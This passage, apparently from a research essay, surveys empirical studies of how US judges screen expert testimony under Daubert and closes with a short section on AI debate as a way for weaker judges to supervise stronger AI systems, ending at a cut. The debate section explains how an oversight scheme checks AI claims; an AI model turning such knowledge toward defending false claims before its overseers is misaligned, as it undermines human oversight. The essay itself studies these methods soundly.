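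Cooper would therefore have judges examine experts sooner. His model is the *Lone Pine* order, named after a 1986 New Jersey case, which makes plaintiffs in large injury suits produce some evidence of harm and causation near the start. In a suit over uranium exposure, for example, a federal judge required an expert's sworn statement for each plaintiff that named the illness, the material responsible and the dates of exposure. Such orders could save a great deal of money when a claim has no scientific support. But some plaintiffs need the defendant's records before an expert can form an opinion, so an early deadline could end a good claim before they get those records.

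### State courts

In state courts, challenges to an expert's reliability may be too rare to end many cases directly. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (Jurs, 2015) reports a survey of judges in the highest trial courts of six states, three of which used Frye and three a Daubert-type test. Of the 158 judges who completed the survey, 32% said they saw a reliability challenge in fewer than 1% of cases with experts, and another 35% said they saw one in 1% to 5% of those cases. About a quarter of the judges had never ruled on one.

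These answers suggest a rough limit on how many cases exclusions could end before trial. If parties challenge an expert's reliability in 5% of cases with experts, and judges exclude some expert evidence in half of those, then exclusions could lead to summary judgment in at most 2.5% of cases with experts.

The limit is approximate because only about 16% of the 996 judges Jurs invited took part, and they estimated from memory. The limit also leaves out plaintiffs who settle or never sue because they expect to lose their expert. Challenges may also be more common in federal court. In South Carolina's federal court, 17 of the 100 later cases had at least one challenge, though not all of those concerned reliability.

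In the Delaware study, cases were more likely to end in settlement or summary judgment after a successful Daubert challenge, according to a summary published by New Jersey Courts (2015). Judges often excluded only part of an expert's testimony, and this also led to fewer trials. The summary presents the result as a benefit because both sides avoided the cost of a trial.

The evidence for this relationship, which Cooper could not find in federal court, is thin. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) designed the study as a pilot to see whether researchers could collect such data. In addition to interviews, the study included a review of civil and criminal files, and Cooper puts the number of cases at 57. With so few cases, a handful of weak claims could account for the pattern. Cooper's draft also cites the Delaware study as finding that cases tended to settle after a judge refused to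 exclude an expert. If settlements followed both exclusions and refusals to exclude, the study supports the bargaining model more than the idea that exclusion in particular ends cases.

### The acetaminophen suits

The Tylenol suits that the Second Circuit revived in *Rutledge* show how an exclusion can end cases on a scale these studies miss. Federal courts had sent hundreds of suits to one judge, Denise Cote in New York, to handle together before trial. Every family had to prove general causation, meaning that acetaminophen taken during pregnancy can cause autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, before a jury could consider whether it had harmed a particular child.

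The families relied on the same experts. According to Schachtman Law, Judge Cote barred all of these experts from testifying, including the epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli. Because the plaintiffs then had no evidence of general causation, the judge gave judgment to the defendants. All the claims failed despite differences between the families, such as how much of the drug a mother had taken.

When the Second Circuit restored four of the six experts in July 2026, it also overturned the judgment, although it did not find that acetaminophen causes autism. This is unusually direct evidence that the exclusions had ended these cases. In Cooper's study, by contrast, a weak claim could have led to both an exclusion and a later defeat.

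Neither of the main federal studies would measure the full effect of such a ruling. Cecil and colleagues left out transferred cases, so most of the families' suits would not have appeared in their samples. Cooper counted challenges to experts, so a dispute over six experts would add six to his total whether the rulings ended one lawsuit or several hundred. Many of the plaintiffs who lose because of Daubert could therefore be in a few large groups of suits that hardly affect either study's results.

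## Whether the screen bears equally on plaintiffs and defendants

A judge who treats both sides alike can still harm plaintiffs more than defendants. When Judge Cote excluded the families' experts in the acetaminophen suits, hundreds of claims failed together. Excluding every defence expert instead would not by itself have won the families any of those claims.

Daubert might hurt plaintiffs more than defendants because defendants challenge more experts, because judges are quicker to exclude plaintiffs' experts, or because losing an expert harms a plaintiff's case more. Strong evidence shows that defendants bring more challenges. Whether judges also exclude plaintiffs' experts more readily seems to depend on the type of case. The greater harm to plaintiffs from losing an expert follows mostly from the burden of proof, but nobody has measured it well.

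### Which side's experts face challenges

In Risinger's sample of 287 federal civil appeals that cited Daubert, defendants brought about 90% of the challenges to experts. That figure is probably unusually high, because plaintiffs who lose an expert are especially likely to appeal. Of the 2,127 trial court rulings that Cooper collected, 71% were on defendants' challenges.

Researchers found almost the same share in two narrower fields. Peruzzi (2025) examined 286 challenges to economists in federal antitrust cases between 1993 and 2021, and 203 (71%) were to plaintiffs' experts. Sundararaman and Tyler, in *A Detailed Study of Court Decisions on Admissibility of Intellectual Property Damages Experts* (2023), collected written rulings from 2015 to 2020 on experts who estimate damages in patent, copyright and similar disputes. Of 403 rulings on individual experts, 278 (69%) concerned a plaintiff's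 expert.

In the 2005–06 cases from South Carolina's federal court, defendants challenged about 13% of the plaintiffs' experts, while plaintiffs challenged about 2% of the defendants'. The two sides retained similar numbers of experts, roughly 210 for plaintiffs and 190 for defendants, so plaintiffs did not face more challenges simply because they hired more experts.

The burden of proof explains much of this. As Peruzzi points out, an antitrust plaintiff needs an economist to establish basic elements of the claim, such as the relevant market. A defendant only has to undermine that analysis, which a good lawyer can sometimes do without an expert. Sundararaman and Tyler, who work for the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, add that a defence expert on damages might only rebut the plaintiff's figures. An expert who offers no figures gives the other side less to attack.

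Money probably matters too. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) studied a decade of securities class actions, in which investors sue as a group. Almost every expert worked mainly for plaintiffs or mainly for defendants. Defence experts had more prestigious academic backgrounds and charged at least 36% more per hour.

Their explanation is that the plaintiffs' lawyers pay for experts up front and earn a share of whatever the plaintiffs recover. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a better expert costs an extra $50,000 and would shift the expected award by $120,000 in favor of the side that hires them. A defendant who hires that expert gains a net $70,000. A plaintiffs' lawyer who keeps a third of the award would gain only $40,000 in fees, less than the extra $50,000, and so hires a cheaper expert.

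Granato and colleagues think better contracts could solve this problem in some individual claims but probably not in class actions, including those over toxic substances. They see the problem as a reason for judges to appoint more neutral experts, which judges rarely do. Peruzzi found only two court-appointed experts in the 286 challenges he studied. If plaintiffs generally have to settle for cheaper experts, more of those experts may deserve a challenge, and more may fail one, even before an impartial judge.

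### How often the challenges succeed

The studies disagree about which side's experts fare worse once someone has challenged them:

| Study | Share of challenges aimed at plaintiffs' experts | Plaintiffs' experts excluded, if challenged | Defence experts excluded, if challenged | Plaintiffs' experts excluded for each defence expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger, civil appeals | about 90% | about 67% | about 50% | about 12 |
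| Cooper | 71% | 50% | 40% | 3.1 |
| Peruzzi | 71% | 34% | 41% | 2.0 |
| Sundararaman and Tyler | 69% | 45% | 49% | 2.0 |

The last three rows count partial exclusions. In all four studies, plaintiffs lost at least twice as many experts as defendants, mostly because they faced more challenges. If judges had excluded both sides' experts at the same rate in Cooper's sample, plaintiffs would still have lost about 2.4 experts for every one defendants lost.

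If each of Risinger's 287 appeals involved one challenge, only about 29 concerned a defence expert, few enough that chance could produce the 17-point gap in success rates. He found similar success rates in his larger sample of trial court opinions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But both samples consist of written opinions, which may overstate exclusions.

Cooper's ten-point gap is probably too wide to be chance. It also varies a good deal with the type of lawsuit:

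| Type of suit | Defendants' challenges: full success | Defendants' challenges: any success | Plaintiffs' challenges: full success | Plaintiffs' challenges: any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torts | 30% | 52% | 16% | 37% |
| Contracts | 23% | 52% | 19% | 43% |
| Civil rights | 21% | 56% | 17% | 37% |
| Intellectual property | 13% | 39% | 22% | 42% |
| Real property | 19% | 38% | 41% | 47% |

In tort cases, where plaintiffs most often need an expert on causation, defendants were almost twice as likely as plaintiffs to win everything they asked for. In intellectual property cases, plaintiffs did slightly better than defendants.

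The gap may also have narrowed over time. Most of Cooper's rulings come from 2006 and 2013. In 2006, defendants fully succeeded in 31% of their challenges and plaintiffs in 16%. In 2013, the figures were 22% and 21%. Two years are not enough to establish a trend, and the mix of cases may have changed between them.

The intellectual property results are consistent with those of Sundararaman and Tyler, who counted exclusions in more detail. An opinion on damages usually contains several steps, and a judge may reject one and accept the others. Sundararaman and Tyler therefore recorded 1,294 separate decisions, about three for each challenged expert. Judges upheld 24% of the objections to plaintiffs' experts and 25% of those to defence experts, not a significant difference. Judges excluded at least part of the testimony of 46% of experts but upheld every objection against only 17%, and both percentages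 were similar for plaintiffs' and defence experts.

Although the national rates are equal, local rates differ widely. In northern California, judges upheld 38% of objections to plaintiffs' experts and 27% of objections to defence experts. In eastern Texas, which had a reputation for leaving questions about expert evidence to juries, the figures were 14% and 23%. Districts that excluded more evidence overall tended to be harder on plaintiffs relative to defendants, but this comparison covers nine districts and the pattern could be due to chance.

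In antitrust, Peruzzi found that defence economists failed more often than plaintiffs' economists. He suggests that plaintiffs challenge an expert only when the faults are obvious, while defendants file many more motions, including weak ones. This is plausible, but the difference was seven points, based on 83 defence experts, and may be due to chance. Cooper found the opposite in an even smaller sample of 35 antitrust challenges, where defendants succeeded at least partly in 59% of their challenges and plaintiffs in 38% of theirs.

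Peruzzi's explanation means that exclusion rates are a poor test of whether judges treat the two sides alike. Suppose that each side offers 100 experts, of whom 20 are unreliable, and that the judge can always tell which ones they are. Defendants challenge 40 of the plaintiffs' experts, including all 20 unreliable ones, so the judge excludes 50% of those challenged. Plaintiffs are more selective and challenge only 20 defence experts, of whom 16 are unreliable, so the judge excludes 80%. The judge appears much harsher towards the defence despite applying the same standard to both sides. Conversely, a judge who really was harsher towards plaintiffs could exclude both sides' experts at equal rates if defendants brought enough hopeless challenges.

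Challenges that never receive a ruling also make it harder to compare plaintiffs with defendants. For *Expert Histories*, Cheng (2025) obtained a commercial database with about 50,000 entries on experts in state and federal courts, but only about 17,000 recorded whether the judge had admitted the expert. He suspects that many of the other cases settled first. Such settlements could distort a comparison between the sides, just as they can distort the overall exclusion rate.

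### Powerful litigants and the judge's politics

A plaintiff can be an injured worker or a large company suing over a patent, so comparing plaintiffs with defendants may miss a difference between weak and powerful litigants. O'Brien and colleagues looked for that difference in a random sample of 811 rulings by federal trial judges between 2015 and 2018. They ranked litigants' capacity to fight lawsuits on an eight-step scale, with individuals at the bottom, publicly traded companies in the upper half and the federal government at the top. They then subtracted the rank of the party defending its expert from the challenger's rank.

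Half of the challengers outranked their opponents, and about a third ranked below them. The predicted chance of excluding everything they objected to rose from 13% for challengers with the greatest disadvantage to 35% for those with the greatest advantage, while the chance of complete failure fell from 65% to 40%. These estimates control for the area of law, the region and which side had hired the expert.

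The extremes are cases between an individual and the federal government. A more typical dispute is between an individual and a publicly traded company, which is four steps higher on the scale. Interpolating between the published figures gives the company roughly a 29% chance of getting the individual's expert completely excluded, and the individual about a 17% chance of doing the same to the company's expert.

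O'Brien and colleagues almost certainly swapped the labels for granted and denied when they described their data. They report that 52% of the challenges were granted in full and 24% were denied, which does not fit their predictions. Between parties of equal rank, the predicted chance of a denial is 31 points higher than that of a full grant and 29 points higher than that of a partial one. Since the three must add up to 100%, about 53% of such challenges should fail, 24% should succeed in part and 22% should succeed completely.

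The study does not show that judges favour powerful litigants. A large company can hire a better expert and better lawyers, and it can settle the cases it expects to lose. The researchers recorded the type of expert but did not directly measure how good the testimony was.

Criminal cases help separate the influence of a party's status from that of the burden of proof, because prosecutors carry the burden, as civil plaintiffs do, but also have the resources of the state. *Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed?* (Dioso-Villa, 2016) cites anecdotal evidence suggesting that judges admit prosecutors' experts more readily than criminal defendants' experts, and civil defendants' experts more readily than plaintiffs', although largely the same rules apply to all. This fits Risinger's finding that criminal defendants almost always failed when they challenged government experts. The burden of proof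 can explain why a side's experts attract challenges, but if it also made judges stricter with those experts, judges should have been strict with prosecutors' experts too.

The effect of rank also varied with the judge's political background, which O'Brien and colleagues measured by a standard score based on the appointing president and, in some cases, the senators from the judge's home state. Before the most conservative judges, each step by which the challenger outranked the other party reduced the chance that the challenge would fail by about 7 percentage points. Before the most liberal judges, each step increased that chance by about 6 points, so the weaker party did better. Rank made little difference before judges in the middle.

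The reversal is clear for challenges that failed or partly succeeded. Ideology had less influence on complete exclusions, where weaker parties had no clear advantage even before liberal judges. Settlements may also explain some of the pattern, because a company can see which judge is assigned to the case before deciding whether to settle.

Differences in the quality of experts could explain the results of any study of this kind. *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* (Helland, 2019) reduces this problem by following plaintiffs' experts who appeared in several lawsuits. The model gives each expert a separate baseline (a fixed effect), so it compares how different judges treated the same person. Ideology still played an important part in whether judges excluded the expert. Differences in credentials or general competence cannot explain this result, but the baseline does not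 capture whether an expert gave a stronger opinion in one case than in another.

Buchman's earlier study, *The Effects of Ideology on Federal Trial Judges' Decisions to Admit Scientific Expert Testimony*, also found that ideology predicted rulings in federal tort suits between 1983 and 2003. It found less evidence that Daubert itself had changed judges' willingness to admit experts, and none that judges worried about being reversed on appeal. These results would be expected if the rule leaves judges a lot of discretion.

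Judges differ widely in how often they uphold objections to experts. Among the ten judges with the most decisions in the intellectual property study, five upheld 11% or less and four upheld between 32% and 42%. The judges with the highest and lowest rates in this group both sat in eastern Texas. Differences between their cases may explain some of this variation, but whether an expert is excluded seems to depend much more on the judge than on which side hired the expert.

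### What each side loses with its expert

Plaintiffs in private antitrust suits, like those in drug and chemical cases, often depend on an expert. *Death by Daubert*, an article on these antitrust suits, argues that courts now let defendants challenge experts far earlier than they used to, and that a premature exclusion can doom a case before it has had a chance to develop.

An exclusion may also harm an expert in later cases. Cheng analysed about 17,000 rulings on 2,057 experts and found that an exclusion in an expert's previous case increased the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, after allowing for how often judges excluded that expert overall. The effect is small, perhaps because lawyers avoid experts whom a judge has recently rejected. But plaintiffs lose more experts than defendants do, so if experts in other fields also work mainly for one side, the effect falls mostly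 on experts whom future plaintiffs would hire.

The difference in what each side has at stake is enough to hurt plaintiffs even when judges exclude both sides' experts equally often. To see this, imagine that each side in every case has one expert, and that the judge excludes each of them with probability q, independently of the other. Plaintiffs win half of the cases in which both experts testify. A plaintiff without an expert always loses. If only the defendant's expert is missing, the plaintiff wins with probability w. The plaintiff's overall chance of winning is then

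(1 − q) × [(1 − q)/2 + qw]

The first factor is the chance that the plaintiff's expert survives the screen. The bracket covers what can happen next, depending on whether the defendant's expert also survives it.

With w = 1, a defendant left without an expert always loses if the plaintiff still has one. This is the most generous assumption possible for plaintiffs, and the formula reduces to (1 − q²)/2, which is below one half whenever judges exclude anyone. In practice, a defendant can still cross-examine the plaintiff's expert or win on another issue. If q is 0.3 and w is 0.7, 100 cases turn out as follows:

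| Whose expert testifies | Cases | Plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49 | 24.5 |
| Plaintiff's only | 21 | 14.7 |
| Defendant's only | 21 | 0 |
| Neither | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 39.2 |

Plaintiffs' wins fall from 50 to about 39. They lose 15 wins when judges exclude 30% of their experts, and regain only about four when judges exclude 30% of the defence experts. Even if judges excluded every defence expert and only 30% of plaintiffs' experts, plaintiffs would win 49 cases, fewer than the original 50.

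In practice, defendants bring more of the challenges, so assuming equal exclusion understates the harm to plaintiffs. If judges excluded 30% of plaintiffs' experts but only 12% of defence experts, roughly the same imbalance that Cooper found in the number of challenges, plaintiffs would win about 37 cases. That is only two or three fewer than with equal exclusion, because most of the harm in the example comes from plaintiffs' need for an expert.

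### What the example leaves out

The result depends on plaintiffs winning half of their cases to begin with. Here b is that starting win rate, and w is the plaintiffs' win rate when the defence expert is excluded. When judges exclude only a few experts, each excluded plaintiff's expert reduces plaintiffs' wins by b on average, and each excluded defence expert increases them by w − b. Excluding equal numbers of experts from each side therefore hurts plaintiffs if w is less than 2b. If b is 50%, plaintiffs cannot gain, because w would have to exceed 100%. If b is lower, they might break even or benefit.

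In Cooper's sample, plaintiffs won about 32% of the cases that did not settle, so the break-even value of w is about 64%. Plaintiffs who won the only challenge in their case went on to win 11 of 17 cases, or 65%. At those rates, a little screening would leave plaintiffs about where they started, and a q of 0.3 would reduce their wins from 32 in 100 to about 29. Seventeen cases are far too few to rely on, and the 32% already includes the effect of exclusions. But the size and even the direction of the effect on plaintiffs depend heavily on how often they would win without screening.

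The example also assumes that a plaintiff always loses without an expert, but many exclusions are partial or concern only damages. In Cooper's cases with a single challenge, plaintiffs who lost all or part of an expert's testimony still won 23 of the 84 cases that did not settle.

The example also simplifies by assuming that exclusions are random. A plaintiff with a weak case is more likely to have a weak expert. If the 30 excluded plaintiffs' experts all belonged to the 50 cases that plaintiffs would have lost anyway, excluding them would not change any results. If all 30 belonged to cases that plaintiffs would have won, the loss would be twice what the example assumes. Weak defence experts may also tend to go with weak defences, in which case excluding them would gain plaintiffs less than the example suggests.

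Most cases settle, so the example describes bargaining positions better than final results. If both sides expect the screen to reduce the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 39%, a $1 million claim is worth about $390,000 instead of $500,000, before legal costs. At that value, the plaintiff's lawyer may decide the case no longer justifies paying for an expert who could survive a challenge.

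## Whether the excluded evidence was unsound

Judges excluded more experts for plaintiffs than for defendants, but this is a reason to criticise the judges only if many of the plaintiffs' excluded experts had sound testimony. Critics of Daubert screening such as Berger and Melnick think many did, and defenders such as Bernstein think few did. The exclusion rate doesn't measure whether the excluded testimony was sound.

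### Two kinds of mistake

A judge who screens experts can exclude sound testimony or admit unsound testimony. Testimony is sound here if the expert applied a reliable method to adequate data and claimed no more than the results supported, even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that three judges each rule on the same 100 challenged experts, of whom 50 are sound and 50 unsound:

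| | Unsound, excluded | Sound, excluded | Unsound, admitted | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who understands the science | 45 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Judge who tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Judge who trusts confident experts | 15 | 35 | 35 | 50% |

The first judge makes 10 mistakes, the second 50 and the third 70, but a researcher who only counted exclusions would think they were equally good. If u is the share of challenged experts who are unsound, a the share of unsound experts the judge excludes, and b the share of sound experts the judge excludes, then

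exclusion rate = u × a + (1 − u) × b

Court records give the exclusion rate but none of the three quantities on the right. A good estimate of u, the share of challenged experts whose evidence is unsound, would help even without the other two. If judges exclude 50 of 100 challenged experts and only 20 of the 100 offer unsound evidence, at least 30 of the exclusions must be mistakes.

The experts whom judges began to exclude after 1993 may also differ from those they were already excluding. In a hypothetical example, judges used to exclude 40 of every 100 challenged experts, 36 of them unsound, and now exclude 60, 44 of them unsound. Although 73% of exclusions are still correct, only eight of the 20 additional experts are unsound, so the change did more harm than good if excluding a sound expert is as bad as admitting an unsound one. Defenders who point to the worst experts and critics who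 point to borderline ones could both be describing their examples accurately.

Judges sometimes exclude testimony for reasons other than unsoundness. In the Federal Judicial Center's 1998 survey, they cited irrelevance and poor qualifications as reasons for exclusion far more often than unreliable methods. A judge is right to exclude a sound study that is irrelevant to the case, so researchers measuring accuracy have to separate rulings on reliability from the rest.

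### How well judges understand the science

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) also asked the 400 randomly chosen state judges in their survey, *Asking the gatekeepers*, what the Daubert factors meant. Only 5% (about 20 judges) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible for an observation to prove a scientific claim wrong. Only 4% (about 16 judges) showed a clear understanding of error rate, or how often a method gives the wrong answer.

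These figures are alarming, but explaining a term in an interview is harder than following an argument about it in a real case, where lawyers on both sides have written briefs on the expert's weaknesses. Some of the judges also worked in states that did not use Daubert, so they had little reason to learn its vocabulary. A judge who doesn't understand error rates might admit a worthless test, or might reject a good study because it reports some uncertainty. The survey therefore gives us reason to doubt that judges reliably exclude bad science, but it doesn't show that they exclude much good science.

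Federal judges may do better, though probably not by as much as their reputation suggests. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019), a law review article on how judges reason about evidence, accepts that their intellectual and professional achievements are exceptional but concludes that the idea of their cognitive superiority is exaggerated at best. Judges who overestimate their own ability may not realise that they need a neutral expert, and so never appoint one.

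Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, give a more favourable account. They read judges' opinions for what they call implicit error rate analysis, in which a judge discusses features of a method that would make it go wrong, such as the lack of a control group, without necessarily saying how often it does. This analysis predicted whether the judge admitted the evidence. They conclude that judges make substantial efforts to assess the science directly, rather than merely checking whether other scientists have published or accepted it.

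If so, it matters less that judges failed to define error rate when Gatowski and colleagues asked them to, because they may recognise a badly designed study without knowing the term. It would also help explain why so few judges in the 1998 survey cited error rates as a reason for restricting testimony. But a judge who has already decided to exclude an expert will naturally write about the method's faults, so the opinion could predict the ruling even if the criticism had no influence on it. A judge's effort to assess a method also doesn't show that the assessment was correct. Someone who understands the field would have to read the expert's report as well as the opinion to check that.

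CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, describes a more recent survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. The judges rated DNA as the most reliable forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints as the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than lay people or lawyers did. Judges with more training also reported excluding a larger share of evidence. Training may help judges notice weak evidence, which would support the defenders of screening. It could also make them suspicious of all evidence, or judges who were already strict could be more likely to seek training. The survey did not measure whether the additional exclusions were correct.

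### Whether rulings depend on the testimony

Another approach is to compare how different judges treat the same expert. If judges assessed only the testimony, and an expert's work stayed about equally good, the order of earlier rulings should not affect the next one. Cheng tested this and found that each past exclusion, however old, raised the risk of exclusion by about a quarter of a point, in addition to the three-point increase after an exclusion in the immediately preceding case. An expert with eight past exclusions would therefore face a risk about two points above their own baseline. The effect was statistically significant for three of Cheng's four measures of an expert's history, and the results were similar for tort cases alone.

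Judges sometimes mention this history. In *Littlejohn v. Solar* (2020), a federal judge in New Jersey excluded an expert on the harm that inaccurate credit reports cause, and cited four other courts that had rejected the same expert's testimony. Cheng mostly approves, because experts depend on the lawyers who hire them, and the fear of losing future work after an exclusion may discourage them from taking extreme positions. Dennis Carlson, the expert excluded in *Kumho Tire*, reportedly changed how he approached his work afterwards.

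If judges copy one another, five exclusions of the same expert are not five independent opinions that the expert is unsound. If the first judge was wrong, the others may have repeated the mistake. Cheng's small estimates suggest that copying explains few repeat exclusions, although the estimates could be too low because some lawyers stop hiring excluded experts. A more basic limitation is that Cheng inferred each expert's baseline from judges' rulings, so an unreliable expert and a sound one whom judges consistently misunderstand would have the same baseline.

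*The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* provides stronger evidence of mistakes because it finds that a judge's ideology affects rulings on the same plaintiffs' experts. If one group of judges excludes 30 of 100 experts and another group, hearing the same testimony, excludes 45, the groups must disagree about at least 15 experts. For each of those, one group is wrong about whether the testimony is sound, so at least 15 of the 200 rulings are mistaken. This reasoning assumes that an expert gives equally sound testimony each time. It can't show whether the stricter or the more lenient judges made the mistakes, so both critics and defenders of screening can cite the result.

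### Whether experts improved

In his article for the Federalist Society, Bernstein claims that Daubert significantly reduced what he calls "quackspertise". If he is right, and state courts responded as federal courts did, the quality of experts should have improved in states that adopted the test.

Helland and Klick (2012), in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate*, used a large dataset of state court litigation to examine whether adopting Daubert changed the observable characteristics of the experts litigants retained in civil cases. They found very little evidence that it did, even in product liability suits, where complaints about junk science had been most common. They concluded that, at least at the state level, adoption had not made expert testimony more rigorous.

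This is the most direct evidence against Bernstein's claim, though it concerns state courts and his claim is mainly about federal ones. The conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. Daubert requires judges to examine an expert's method, and a distinguished scientist can use a bad one. The Ninth Circuit thought the plaintiffs' experts in the Bendectin cases had impressive credentials, but their testimony was still excluded. If lawyers responded to Daubert by asking the same experts to do more careful work, the testimony would improve without any change in the experts' observable characteristics.

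The effect may also have been too small to detect. If judges exclude one expert in 40, and lawyers replace each excluded expert with someone who has a doctorate, the share of experts with doctorates rises by at most 2.5 percentage points. That would be hard to detect if the share already varied from year to year. If the convergence thesis is right and judges in Frye states had become equally strict, a state's formal adoption of Daubert would also make little difference to whom lawyers hired.

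Helland and Klick's result doesn't directly support the critics either. Their data cover the experts litigants retained, not the ones judges rejected, so they can't show whether the rejected testimony was sound.

### Unsound evidence that judges admitted

Scientists who have assessed the courts' record complain mostly about the bad evidence that judges let in. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of articles on science in court in the journal of the National Academy of Sciences. It describes the rules meant to guard against junk science as "often leaky, ineffective, and inadequate" in practice. A federal appeals judge and a law professor are among the five people who wrote it, so the criticism does not come only from scientists.

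Their main subject is forensic evidence in criminal cases, where researchers have an independent measure of accuracy. A technique invented in the 1980s for copying tiny amounts of DNA allowed laboratories to test biological material from old crime scenes. They identified hundreds of prisoners who did not match the material linked to the crimes they had been convicted of. These results cast doubt on older forensic methods that courts had relied on for decades, such as comparing marks and patterns by eye. A 2009 National Academy of Sciences study found serious weaknesses in how practitioners validated such methods, and a presidential advisory council raised further concerns in 2016. Many of these methods are still common, and judges often admit evidence based on them.

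Albright and colleagues describe a forensic witness who said his error rate was zero because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. Juries may have convicted those defendants because they believed him, so the convictions could not confirm that he was right. Similarly, a judge's decision to exclude an expert's evidence does not prove that the evidence was unsound.

Psychological tests provide a second independent measure. *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts* (Neal, Slobogin and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 364 assessment tools that psychologists reported using in legal cases, and separately analysed legal challenges to such evidence. Experts had favourably rated only 40% of the tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Verdict Is In*. Lawyers rarely challenged evidence based on the tools. SADO, Michigan's public defender office for appeals,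 reports that only six of 19 challenges succeeded.

If the 19 challenged tools were typical of all 364, and every tool without a favourable rating was unsound, judges should have excluded about 11 of them, so they wrongly admitted at least five. Both assumptions are doubtful, because psychologists may use the better tools more often and a tool can lack a favourable rating without being worthless. Nineteen challenges is also a very small sample. But the reasons judges gave suggest that they admitted some unsound evidence. At trial, a main reason for rejecting a challenge was that the jury should weigh the tool's weaknesses. On appeal, a main reason was deference to the trial judge. A court can give either reason without deciding that the tool works. Neal told Medical Xpress (2020) that courts "do not appear to be calibrated" to how strong the assessments are.

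The forensic and psychological findings are evidence against the claim that Daubert removed most bad science from the courts. They fit Schwartz and Silverman's complaint that some judges are too lenient, and they offer little support for Melnick's concern that some sound testimony never reaches a jury. But judges may be too lenient in criminal cases and too strict in toxic tort cases, where no later test can establish what caused a particular child's birth defect.

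### Science that is still in dispute

The hardest cases for a judge involve evidence that competent scientists disagree about. Albright, writing alone in the same collection, points out that when researchers disagree, they can do another experiment, so their argument gradually produces more knowledge. He calls this a generative adversarial system. Litigation is a terminal one, because the parties have to finish the argument with whatever evidence exists.

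A scientist can sensibly wait for others to reproduce a striking result, but a judge who excludes it for lack of corroboration has in effect decided the case against the party that needs it. Albright notes that some people therefore argue for admitting unorthodox science liberally, because they believe the truth will emerge when each side attacks the other's evidence. He thinks this may be right, but he sees a greater difficulty when two interpretations both seem plausible and have serious supporters, because the jury then hears competing versions of the truth and has no further experiment to decide between them.

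Melnick's example of butadiene fits the critics' account, because a judge who insisted on human studies would at first have excluded testimony that was sound and correct. The Bendectin experts, by contrast, disagreed with a large body of human studies. To choose between the critics and the defenders, we would need to know how many excluded experts had evidence like that on butadiene and how many were more like the Bendectin experts. Neither the surveys of judges nor the counts of rulings include this information.

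### A blind review of expert reports

The most direct test would be to have scientists assess the testimony without knowing what the judge decided. In federal civil cases, hired experts normally have to give the other side a written report before trial. Researchers could collect reports that one side had challenged as unreliable, including those from cases that settled before a ruling, along with a sample of reports that nobody challenged. They would remove the names of the experts and parties and anything that revealed the ruling, then send each report to at least three scientists in the relevant field who did not work for litigants.

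Following Rule 702, reviewers should be asked whether the expert had enough data, used a method that a competent researcher might use, applied it properly, and drew a conclusion that stayed within the results. Asking only whether they agreed with the conclusion would mark sound minority opinions as failures, and critics of the screen are most concerned about those opinions. Scientists may also expect much stronger proof than a civil court does. It would therefore be best to record disagreement between reviewers as a separate result. If two reviewers accept a method and one rejects it, the testimony is contestable, and classifying it as either sound or unsound would hide this.

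Hindsight is harder to control for. A reviewer who knows that later studies found no link between a drug and an illness may judge an early report too harshly. Researchers could give reviewers only the literature available on the date of the ruling, but specialists would still know about the later studies.

The reviewers will also make mistakes, which researchers could measure by adapting a method from the Houston crime laboratory. Albright and colleagues describe how the laboratory tests its examiners by slipping fake evidence with a known answer into their ordinary work. Researchers could similarly mix in some reports with a serious error inserted, and give other reviewers corrected versions of the same reports. If reviewers often missed the errors or rejected the corrected versions, researchers should have less confidence in their verdicts on the real reports.

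The study could be fairly small. If reviewers found 70% of excluded reports unsound and 50% of admitted ones, about 95 reports of each kind would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Three reviewers per report would mean about 570 reviews. Bernstein would expect a wide gap, with few sound reports among those excluded, while Berger would expect reviewers to find many of the excluded reports sound, especially in toxic tort cases. If reviewers rated the two groups about the same, judges would be doing little better than the coin toss in the table.

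Comparing strict and lenient judges could then show what stricter screening adds. Many federal courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so judges in the same court should see similar reports. If the strict judges exclude everything that the lenient ones would, the difference between the two groups' exclusions would show how much sound and unsound testimony the extra strictness removes. This would measure the borderline exclusions that the two camps disagree about most, although it would not recreate the change in 1993.

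The acetaminophen suits would be a poor first choice, even though the trial judge and the appeals court disagreed about four of the six experts. The suits have had so much publicity that few epidemiologists could review the experts' reports without recognising them. Less prominent cases would be better if researchers could obtain the reports, which parties exchange privately and do not always file with the court.

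## What stricter screening of arguments would do to the two sides in AI debate

Critics and defenders of Daubert screening still disagree partly because nobody knows the right answer in many cases. Designers of AI debates also have to choose how strict a judge should be, but they can test their choice on questions with known answers. A strict judge could, for example, give no credit to any claim that nobody can check.

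### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems stronger than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person (or a weaker AI standing in for one) picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, which gives it a reason to expose its opponent's false claims. The hope is that this makes false claims harder to defend than true ones.

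The judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program and a second AI that reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only one step that relies on a software library. They then disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can quickly look up without reading the rest of the code.

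In 2018 the only experiment on AI debate was a basic one with images of handwritten digits. The theoretical case was stronger, because a judge with little computing power can in principle settle very complex questions by judging a debate. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

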